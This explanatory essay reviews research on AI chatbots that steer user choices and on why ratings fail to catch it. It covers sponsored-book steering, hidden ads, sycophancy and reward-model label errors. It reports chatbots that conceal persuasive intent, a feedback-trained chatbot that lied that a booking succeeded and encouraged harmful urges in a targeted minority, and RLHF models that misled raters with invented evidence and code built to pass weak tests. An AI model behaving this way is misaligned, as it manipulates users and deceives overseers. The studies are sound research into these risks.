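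A low average score could therefore mean that few people noticed bias, or that many noticed it but named the wrong books. With the persuading chatbot, clearly few people noticed. Only 22.3% reported bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the score of 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801).

These figures also give a minimum for how many people the chatbot steered without their reporting it. It redirected at least 34 in every 100 people to a sponsored book, but only 22 in 100 reported bias, so at least 12 in 100 were redirected and did not report it. The true number is probably higher, because some of those who reported bias must have chosen another book or would have picked the sponsored one anyway. The figures give no such minimum for the chatbot that hid its intent. It redirected about 14 people in 100, and about 15 in 100 reported bias, hardly more than the 11 in 100 who did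 so when the chatbot was not persuading anyone.

Hiding the intent also cut the chatbot's effect for the imaginary sponsor by more than half. But a company might accept a smaller effect if customers complain less.

The question about bias was an imperfect test of whether people noticed the steering. Even among people shown the warning and the labels, 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some of them probably saw the labels but did not think of an openly promoted book as evidence of bias, and Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar. In the unlabeled version, too, some people may have noticed that the chatbot recommended one book especially strongly and taken this for an honest recommendation.

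Salvi and colleagues also asked only the people who had already reported bias to name the favored books. Asking everyone, as Grassi and colleagues did with swapped pictures, would have better separated those who noticed nothing from those who noticed something but did not call it bias.

### When people have a reason to look

An earlier experiment found much more awareness. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the UK questioned a chatbot about two Haruki Murakami novels and then said which they would want to buy. The chatbot promoted one novel to half of them and the other to the rest. Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said the chatbot had tried to influence them, and 96% of those correctly named the book it had promoted.

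Participants knew from the instructions that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They could also earn £2 for correctly answering the questions about steering, which gave them a reason to mention a vague suspicion. Favoritism is also easy to spot with only two books, and the chatbot mentioned the promoted novel about 1.7 times as often as the other.

The 61% figure may still be too high. Every chatbot in the experiment was steering its user, so we don't know how many people would have suspected a neutral one after reading the same instructions. But guessing can't explain why those who said yes were nearly always right about the direction.

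People were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a novel when the chatbot promoted that novel rather than the other one. The effect was still clear among people who had noticed the steering, although it may have been somewhat smaller.

### Labels on advertisements

In the e-book experiment, the warning and labels raised the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4. As with the warnings about biased writing assistants, people learned that the system was biased but not what they would have chosen otherwise.

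These labels were hard to miss, but Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a more discreet one in *GenAI Advertising*. They built a chatbot that worked products into its answers while 179 Americans used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For one group, each answer with an advertisement had a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. About half of this group said they hadn't noticed the link, and hardly anyone clicked on it.

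Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertisements noticed that the chatbot mentioned products or brands, but fewer realized that these mentions were advertisements. One participant thought the chatbot was giving suggestions. Another, who was writing a story, thought the chatbot mentioned Marvel only because it was relevant to the plot.

A commercial motive is harder to see in a chatbot's answer than on a search page, where an advertisement usually occupies its own space. If Nora asks a chatbot for a week of cheap dinners and it recommends a particular brand of pasta sauce, she can't easily tell whether the recommendation is an advertisement, because a chatbot without advertising might have made it too. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues rated answers with unlabeled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements.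 Once they learned about the advertisements, many called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

The experiment measured whether people recognized advertising, but not whether they bought or came to prefer the products. The chatbot advertised at every relevant opportunity, almost eight times per conversation on average. Tang and colleagues point out that people might find occasional advertisements even harder to identify.

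### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

The transcripts from the e-book experiment help explain why so few people reported bias. The persuading chatbot praised sponsored books lavishly, though its praise was rarely plainly false, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. It also played down the alternatives. Caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common.

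People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. They were next most likely to choose it when the chatbot had tailored its description of the sponsored book to their stated tastes. The chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, so these are correlations. Customers who already leaned towards the sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to use these tactics more.

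Suppose a chatbot that is paid to sell a biography tells Nora that a novel is well written but takes a while to get going. This sounds candid and may even be true. If she asked herself whether the chatbot was pushing something, she would probably look for exaggerated praise of the biography, not for something left out about the novel. To recognize the omission, she would need to know how the chatbot would have described the novel if nobody were paying it to sell the biography.

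Asking an AI system for a neutral comparison table can reduce steering even if the user hasn't noticed it. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested language models whose instructions hinted that they should favor a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. In two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

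A table makes it harder to praise one option and neglect another, because every option gets the same columns. But Maier and colleagues tested models rather than shoppers, and the instructions contained only a mild hint. A chatbot told to sell a product by any effective means might choose columns that make that product look good. Tables also work better for flights, which people can compare on price and duration, than for novels.

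### A book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues tested whether people valued the books they had been steered toward by letting each participant keep the book they had chosen or take one dollar instead. Across the groups, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no detectable difference between groups. Among users of the persuading chatbot, 37.6% kept it, compared with 33.1% of those who had used the search page. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, since people who had just gone along with it should have been more likely to take the money.

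These percentages include everyone in a group, even people who didn't choose a sponsored book. If the third of participants whom the chatbot redirected had been 10 points less likely to keep their books, the group's overall rate would have fallen by only about 3 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The chatbot's praise may also have made people who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway more eager to keep it, which would have offset a drop among the people it redirected.

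A more basic problem is that people chose between the book and a dollar, not between the book and the one they would have chosen without the chatbot. Suppose that before the conversation Nora would have valued the novel at $1.60 and the biography at $1.50, and that the chatbot gets her to choose the biography. There are at least three possible explanations:

| What happened | Value of the novel afterwards | Value of the biography afterwards | Would she take $1 for the biography? | Would she swap it for the novel? |
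|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot changed her preference | $1.60 | $2.00 | No | No |
| The chatbot redirected a choice between two similar books | $1.60 | $1.50 | No | Yes |
| She became attached to the biography after choosing it | $1.60 | $1.80 | No | No |

Nora keeps the biography in every case, so the dollar offer can't show which explanation is right. An offer to swap the book for another from the same list would reveal a redirected choice. Telling a changed preference from attachment would be harder, because the researchers would need to know how much she valued the biography just before she chose it. Attachment is plausible, since people in the card-trick experiments came to prefer faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. Attachment would still be a preference shift, because without the chatbot she would have become attached to a different book.

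I suspect redirected choices explain much of the result. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot almost everyone took two dollars instead of the book. Most of them evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked. The alternatives also closely matched the same request, so someone steered to the sponsored book usually lost little. This may also help explain why people reported so little bias, since a book that fits the request gives them no reason to wonder why it was recommended. The same tactics could do far more damage if a chatbot were selling insurance or flights at twice the price.

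The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and that the experiment was about persuasion, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, a drop that could have been due to chance.

Five points is a larger change than it sounds, because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the group with the unlabeled persuading chatbot, 26 of the about 150 people who had kept their book, or one in six, gave it up. Five people switched from the dollar to a book. In the search group, 10 of about 130 gave up their book.

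Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as a reaction against manipulation. It could also be a sensible correction. Someone who had treated the chatbot's enthusiasm as evidence that the book was good has less reason to want it after learning that the enthusiasm was paid for. Either way, some people cared about the new information and had not worked it out for themselves. The drop was just as large among those who had already seen the warning and labels, so the researchers' explanation must have added something even for them, perhaps just the suggestion that they had been manipulated.

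### Summaries that people rank below reviews

AI systems can also influence shoppers without anyone trying to sell a particular product. Amazon, for example, shows an AI-generated summary of customer reviews above the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product from 1 to 5 after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers rewrote real summaries to create a favorable and an unfavorable version of each.

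The summaries shifted people's ratings by about 0.9 points when people read them before the reviews and by about 0.4 points when they read them afterwards. The order hardly changed the influence of the reviews.

Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They placed the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had changed their rating more. In about 5%, they ranked the summary higher even though the reviews had changed their rating more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them, and that making people more skeptical of AI may not help, because these participants were already skeptical.

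That is plausible, but a helpfulness ranking is a doubtful measure of perceived influence. Suppose Nora rates a camera 3 after reading the description, 5 after reading a favorable summary, and still 5 after reading four favorable reviews. By the researchers' measure, the summary moved her two points and the reviews moved her none. She might reasonably say that the reviews were more helpful, because their details convinced her that the summary was right. The reviews might also have taken her to 5 on their own if she had never seen the summary.

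Some of the imbalance was also inevitable, because people who rank reviews above summaries 84% of the time will make most of their mistakes in that direction, whatever the cause. In about two-thirds of cases, people gave the higher rank to the source that had changed their rating more, so they had some awareness of what had moved them. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they acknowledge that asking people to rate each source separately would have been more informative than asking for a ranking.

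### False ratings on the screen

Recommender systems had a similar influence long before chatbots. Many show a prediction of how much the user will like something, such as four stars for a film. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) reports that users tend to give ratings closer to the prediction they see, whether or not it is accurate. People who rated the same films twice without seeing a prediction gave fairly consistent answers, so the shift was not just random variation.

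People who rate a film they saw years ago may use the system's predicted rating to fill gaps in their memory. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports experiments in which people rated television programs immediately after watching them. The ratings they were shown still influenced their own, so fading memory can't explain the shift.

People can rate a program higher without enjoying it more. Nora might feel that a program was about average, see a predicted rating of four and a half stars, and decide that average programs must get four stars on this site. Her use of the scale would have changed, but not her enjoyment. A change in how people use the scale can't easily explain effects on what they do with their money, though, and Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) say in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that earlier research had found effects on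 economic behavior as well as on ratings.

*Is seeing believing?* reports that users can detect systems that manipulate them with false predictions. A viewer who has watched a bad film can compare it with the star rating on the screen, but someone choosing an unread book from a chatbot's descriptions has nothing to check the descriptions against.

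## Do approval and satisfaction ratings register the shift?

A company that runs a chatbot can't easily ask every user whether a conversation changed what they want, but it can ask for a thumbs up or down. Such a rating might reveal a preference shift even if the user couldn't describe it. For example, if being steered left people vaguely dissatisfied, they would rate those conversations lower.

### Thumbs up for misleading conversations

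Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a closely related question using ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI model flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or take over personal decisions. For example, a chatbot might agree that someone's colleagues are spying on them, call their partner toxic, or write every message they send to an ex.

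Flagged conversations got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds and across subject areas.

A flag meant only that a conversation could have such an effect, but a smaller number of transcripts contained signs that it had. Users who had visibly adopted a false belief also gave more thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or judged someone against their own values. These users often expressed regret, such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

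The obvious explanation is that ratings fall when people notice that something went wrong. If Nora comes to believe that her colleagues are spying on her, and still believes it when she rates the conversation, she will think the chatbot helped her discover something important. But if she sends a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regrets it, she knows its help was bad. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, most of the users who had acted on false beliefs kept expressing them.

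This is probably right, but the ratings are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because the AI model identified both groups partly by what they said. It counted remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of an adopted belief. People usually rate a chatbot well if they thank it and badly if they complain to it, whatever it did to them. Neither group would include someone who quietly adopted a false belief, or someone who regretted a message a week later and never went back to the chat to say so.

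Sharma and colleagues add that users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs up might have been for a different part. The researchers also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who confide in a chatbot may simply rate generously. But the ratings weren't lower, as they should have been if users had noticed these problems and disliked them.

High ratings from users don't automatically produce a reward model that favors such answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit problematic answers, such as moral judgments made on the user's behalf. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had a standard reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best. Its picks contained about as many problematic answers as a random selection would have, so it neither strongly favored these answers nor filtered them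 out. However, the AI model that judged the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

### Better ratings for taking the user's side

Experiments can supply the comparison missing from the Claude data, because researchers can randomly assign which answer a person gets. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified for some participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the others.

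Afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who had used the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

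In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read one answer. The sycophantic answer shifted their judgment of who was right by two points, about twice as much as in the live conversations, but the difference in quality ratings was again 9%. Cheng and colleagues (2026) have since published a version of this work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

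Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot. A chatbot that insists the user behaved badly also shifts opinions, so the one-point difference combines two shifts in opposite directions. Participants may also have rated the critical chatbot lower than they would have rated a neutral one, rather than rating the sycophantic one higher. Either way, a developer comparing the ratings would see the chatbot that told people they were right score higher. In the imagined conflicts, which came from an online forum, that chatbot would have scored higher by contradicting most of the forum's readers, who had judged the person to be in the wrong.

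Participants' written comments suggest that many did not see the sycophantic chatbot as taking their side. The comments described it as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they described the critical chatbot that way.

A chatbot can also earn good ratings while misleading people about facts. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot that was allowed to invent evidence argued for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

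| | Chatbot promoting the theory | Chatbot arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, as a share of those supporting its side | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| How much new information it gave (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| How collaborative it seemed (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Bias ratings did not detectably differ between the two chatbots. The second experiment, which used a chatbot with its normal safeguards, gave similar results. However, Costello and colleagues report that when they pooled the conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, across all four experiments, people rated the chatbot arguing against the theory slightly higher. They don't explain the reversal, and their discussion repeats the earlier finding. The promoting chatbot's higher ratings are therefore clear only in the first two experiments.

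Participants gave these ratings immediately after the conversation, before the researchers told them about the false claims. A second conversation, which corrected those claims, left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. The researchers did not ask them to rate the first chatbot again, so the study does not show how much their opinion of it changed because they learned about the deception.

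### Growing more confident without learning anything

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that even a perfectly rational person who doesn't want flattery could mistakenly rate sycophantic answers highly. Suppose Nora has to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, and she guesses that they go up by two. An agreeable chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. Nora becomes more confident because the example fits her guess. But the chatbot chose it to fit, so it gives her almost no evidence about whether she is right.

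Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that people who mistake such examples for independent evidence become surer of their first guess but get no closer to the truth on average. They then gave the task to 557 people, using the rule that all the numbers were even. Of the participants shown randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

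The researchers did not ask for satisfaction ratings. But a user who leaves a conversation more confident in a wrong answer, and never learns that the answer was wrong, has little reason to give a thumbs down.

### Lower ratings without more changes of opinion

Ratings can be high when a chatbot misleads people and low when it doesn't. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one language model. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. They first had a simulated user repeatedly press the model to accept a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

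| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions after which the person's opinion had changed | Discussions after which their confidence had fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. People also trusted the ordinary version more. Ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ detectably from those of the ordinary version, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic.

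Satisfaction scores differed clearly between the versions, even though the versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions. Counting changes is a crude measure because it ignores their direction and size. People moved further from the neutral point in 28.3% of discussions with the ordinary version, compared with 19.0% with the accuracy-first one. Nobody answered the questions twice without talking to an AI, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the conversation.

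The accuracy-first version was the most likely to leave people less confident, though the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline. If the difference is real, it may help explain the low ratings, since people can feel themselves becoming less sure and may not enjoy it. Becoming surer of what they already think is more comfortable and gives them less reason to suspect the chatbot.

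Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its manner. They also measured accuracy in a separate test, so participants may never have heard a false statement in their own discussions. The results therefore don't show that people would knowingly choose a less accurate assistant.

### Users who catch the flattery

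Some users notice sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, and looked for descriptions of how people had spotted sycophancy.

The simplest clue was stock praise. Users became suspicious when the chatbot called every question "beautiful" or "fantastic". One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup tested it by proposing bad business ideas, and it supported all of them. Another pretended to be someone else to see how the answers would change. People also put the same question to other chatbots or older versions of ChatGPT, or checked the answers against books and web searches. Some found that the chatbot gave contradictory answers about medicine or car repairs depending on how they phrased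 the question.

Apart from spotting stock phrases, these methods rely on comparison. The startup founder tested whether ChatGPT had made him overconfident by giving it an idea whose quality he already knew, rather than by looking inward. Nora can't do this with books she hasn't read.

Noshin and colleagues can't say what share of users notice sycophancy, because users who don't notice it don't post about it. Even a user who dismisses it as flattery when an AI calls her plan brilliant may think better of the plan afterward.

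Not all users who notice an AI system's affirmation object to it. Some, especially those dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation, told the forum that they wanted it. A thumbs up from one of these users might reflect a considered judgment that they needed comfort. Someone who mistook the comfort for an impartial opinion could give the same rating, and the company would have no way to tell the two apart.

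### Paid raters who defend the answer they rejected

Paid raters might seem more reliable than users because judging is their job, and because they judge answers to other people's questions and so have less reason to enjoy flattery. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the card trick from the choice blindness experiments to test how closely such raters keep track of their own judgments.

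Fifty people recruited online each picked the better AI answer in 20 pairs. After half of these choices, a new page showed one answer, said the person had picked it, and asked why it was better. In four cases per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. The other answer was no longer visible, and neither answer had a label that could have revealed the swap.

Raters did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none. One rater had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

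Wu had AI models compare each rater's explanation with both answers, then checked the models' work. In 21% of the swaps, the rater's reasons fitted the answer on the screen. In 34.5%, they fitted the answer the rater had originally chosen, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match to either (for example, "Good response. I like it").

Wu interprets the 34.5% as a sign that people remembered their original choice without realizing that the page showed something else. They may instead have already had a reason in mind and typed it without reading the page carefully. Online raters want to finish, and nothing had suggested that they should check. Nine people reported no swaps at the time but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed swaps without reporting them.

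The software recorded the raters' choices before the swap, so a developer who trained a reward model on those choices would have been using what the raters actually preferred. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels in real training data are wrong. In some of the experiments with faces, defending the wrong answer changed people's later choices. This experiment does not show whether it also changed how people rated later pairs.

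The result does suggest that asking raters to review or explain their choices is a poor way to catch errors that arise later, such as software storing the wrong answer. Wu mentions one such error, a scoring bug in the widely used ratings dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

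Replacing human raters with AI models might not solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, since their real choice was still in the conversation. But when someone correctly stated a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, most models gave in, at a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models with usable results.

### How wrong labels can go unnoticed

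Wu also tested what happens when many labels are wrong, using a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers. He flipped some labels at random, so that the rejected answer counted as the chosen one, and trained reward models on the result.

In a reward model of this kind, the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, called the reward margin, determines how likely the model thinks it is that a rater would prefer the chosen one:

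probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Developers often check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it scores the answer that raters chose higher than the one they rejected. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so the gap can shrink a lot without changing the accuracy.

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A well-trained model will give A a lead of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Now someone flips 16% of the labels at random. The share of labels favoring A becomes:

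0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.704

The lead falls to ln(0.704/0.296) = 0.87, a drop of more than a third. But A still has the higher score, so the model ranks this pair correctly.

In Wu's experiment, the average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a small reward model, and about 33% for a larger one. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who monitored accuracy alone could easily miss the problem. Comparing the model with one trained on clean labels would reveal it, but a developer who had clean labels would not need to use the flawed ones.

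As the calculation shows, a smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, since a model trained on less reliable labels should be less confident. To see whether the flipped labels did practical harm, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had flipped, the less the picks improved on a random answer. With half the labels flipped, which leaves no information in them, the picks were no better than random answers. Even then, the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

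The damage depended on which labels were wrong as well as how many. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping those on the 30% with the largest margins left much of it intact. This is discouraging, because people are probably easiest to sway when two answers seem about equally good.

These simulations leave out the most important feature of steering, which is that it pushes raters' errors in the same direction. Wu flipped labels without regard to what the answers said, so many of the errors would cancel out. If flattery sways raters, nearly all the errors will favor flattering answers. Hiring more raters reduces random errors but doesn't correct one that most raters share, and a system trained on their ratings can learn to exploit it.

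## What does a system learn from ratings that it can influence?

A system trained on people's ratings can raise them by exploiting tastes people already have, such as a liking for flattery. If it interacts with the same people repeatedly, it can also raise its ratings by changing their tastes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned high ratings, and people who have come to like what it offers will rate it highly.

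### Ten days of recommendations

Suppose a reading app sends Nora one extract a day for ten days, from either a novel (X) or a biography (Y), and she rates each extract from 0 to 1. At the start she values X at 0.6 and Y at 0.4. After the app shows her Y once, she values it at 0.9 from the next day on, while her value for X stays at 0.6.

always X: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0

always Y: 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5

always Y, by her original preferences: 10 × 0.4 = 4.0

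An app that maximizes total approval will send Y every day, although Nora's original preferences favor X by 6.0 to 4.0. More generally, if a₁ is the extract on day 1 and v₁ is how much Nora values each extract on that day, the app maximizes:

total approval = v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂) + … + v₁₀(a₁₀)

Each choice determines that day's rating in the sum and may also change what Nora values on every later day. The app can therefore raise the sum by sending what she already likes or by shifting her preferences toward something easier to satisfy, and both kinds of increase count equally. Sending Y lowers the first day's rating by 0.2 but raises each later day's by 0.3, so by day two the sum is 0.1 higher than it would otherwise have been.

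Nora's last rating of 0.9 has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps she had never read a good biography, and the first extract showed her what she had been missing. Or perhaps the biographies are celebrity gossip that keeps her wanting the next revelation, and two weeks ago she would have been dismayed to learn that she would give up novels for them. Her ratings are the same in both cases, so asking her for more would not show which explanation is right.

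*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that a different story can make the influence in its examples seem desirable without any change to the mathematics. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions shape some preferences on purpose, as when public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A former smoker and a new believer in a conspiracy theory might both be glad that they changed. Telling such cases apart requires knowing how the change came about, which a rating doesn't record.

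### Whose preferences should count?

If a person's preferences change while they use an AI system, its developer has to decide which preferences the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which the person's reward function, the rule that scores each outcome, depends on their current beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change all of these. The table applies three of the possible answers to Nora.

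| Preferences that count | Always X | Always Y | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 6.0 | 4.0 | Can hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
| Those she has on each day | 6.0 | 8.5 | Rewards changing her if later approval outweighs early dislike |
| Those she has at the end | 6.0 | 9.0 | Ignores her early dislike altogether |

In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. He hates the first item and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later item +100. If his current preferences count at each step, converting him gives the recommender a positive total from the third item on. If only his final preferences count, the total is positive from the first item.

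Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closest to using final preferences, because people compare answers after reading them. A rater may choose an answer because it persuaded them while they were reading it.

Counting only initial preferences can trap people, even though it seems safer. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system has an incentive to pull him back whenever he starts to doubt them. The system may also still change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he wants to leave.

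The paper compares eight objectives. One of the most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as well off as if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, the system would therefore do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful, though they take some comfort in people managing to help one another without having solved this problem.

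Personalized assistants make the choice more pressing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes them for aiming at the preferences they currently infer, which leaves no room for changes in the user or in society. It also extends the question to whole populations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors personalization but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users toward its own objectives and then appears to serve their wishes. Neither claim comes with a measurement of how often the problem it describes occurs.

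### When a system acts on the incentive

A system can have an incentive without learning to act on it. If Nora's app learns only from each day's rating and ignores later effects, it may never learn that today's biography raises tomorrow's rating. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive hidden and tests whether it stays hidden.

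Researchers built a game in which cooperating loses a player half a point in the current round but gains it one point in the next. A program that learns only from the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training, programs almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With this procedure, the programs often learned to cooperate. Those that happened to cooperate scored better because they gained points from their earlier moves, so the procedure copied them.

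The same procedure had a similar effect in a simulated news service. It made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers had programmed the simulated users to grow more interested in whatever they saw, so the simulation shows only that the choice of training method can increase this drift.

Companies do something comparable when they test several versions of a product and keep the one with the best ratings after a month. Even if each version learned only from immediate ratings, the version that happened to make users easier to please would have an advantage. An engineer who checks only the training objective could miss this.

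### Learning to manipulate simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from thumbs up and thumbs down. The researchers started with a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good and bad ratings, then repeated the cycle with more simulated users.

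Harmful behavior appeared within a few cycles. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of going. In another, users with a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, rated answers highly when they supported the urge, so the chatbot learned to encourage it.

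The scenario closest to preference shift involved users who were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead, enjoyed the experience and rated the chatbot well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, because they designed the harmful choice to feel good.

In the scenario with harmful urges, the researchers also set up the users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize that 2% from the background information it had about each user. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. A developer who looked at average scores or read a few random conversations would probably have missed the problem too.

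The experiments involved no real people, so they show what training does with ratings like these but not how many users would give them. Some real users do reward harmful answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a user praises a model for answers that break its safety rules. But that user got what they asked for, and the more worrying users are those who don't realize that an answer has harmed them.

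### Learning to convince real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then judged whether each answer or program was correct, with three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for judging correctly. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check these judgments.

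| Task | Rise in approval after training (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

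The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. The question-answering models had become better at defending wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people usually tried. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models' mistakes fooled people much less often.

The raters had limited time and would probably have caught more mistakes with more of it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to win approval its answers haven't earned, and that the rater may not realize it. Because the raters were judging facts, it doesn't show a change in anyone's preferences.

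### How training magnifies a small bias

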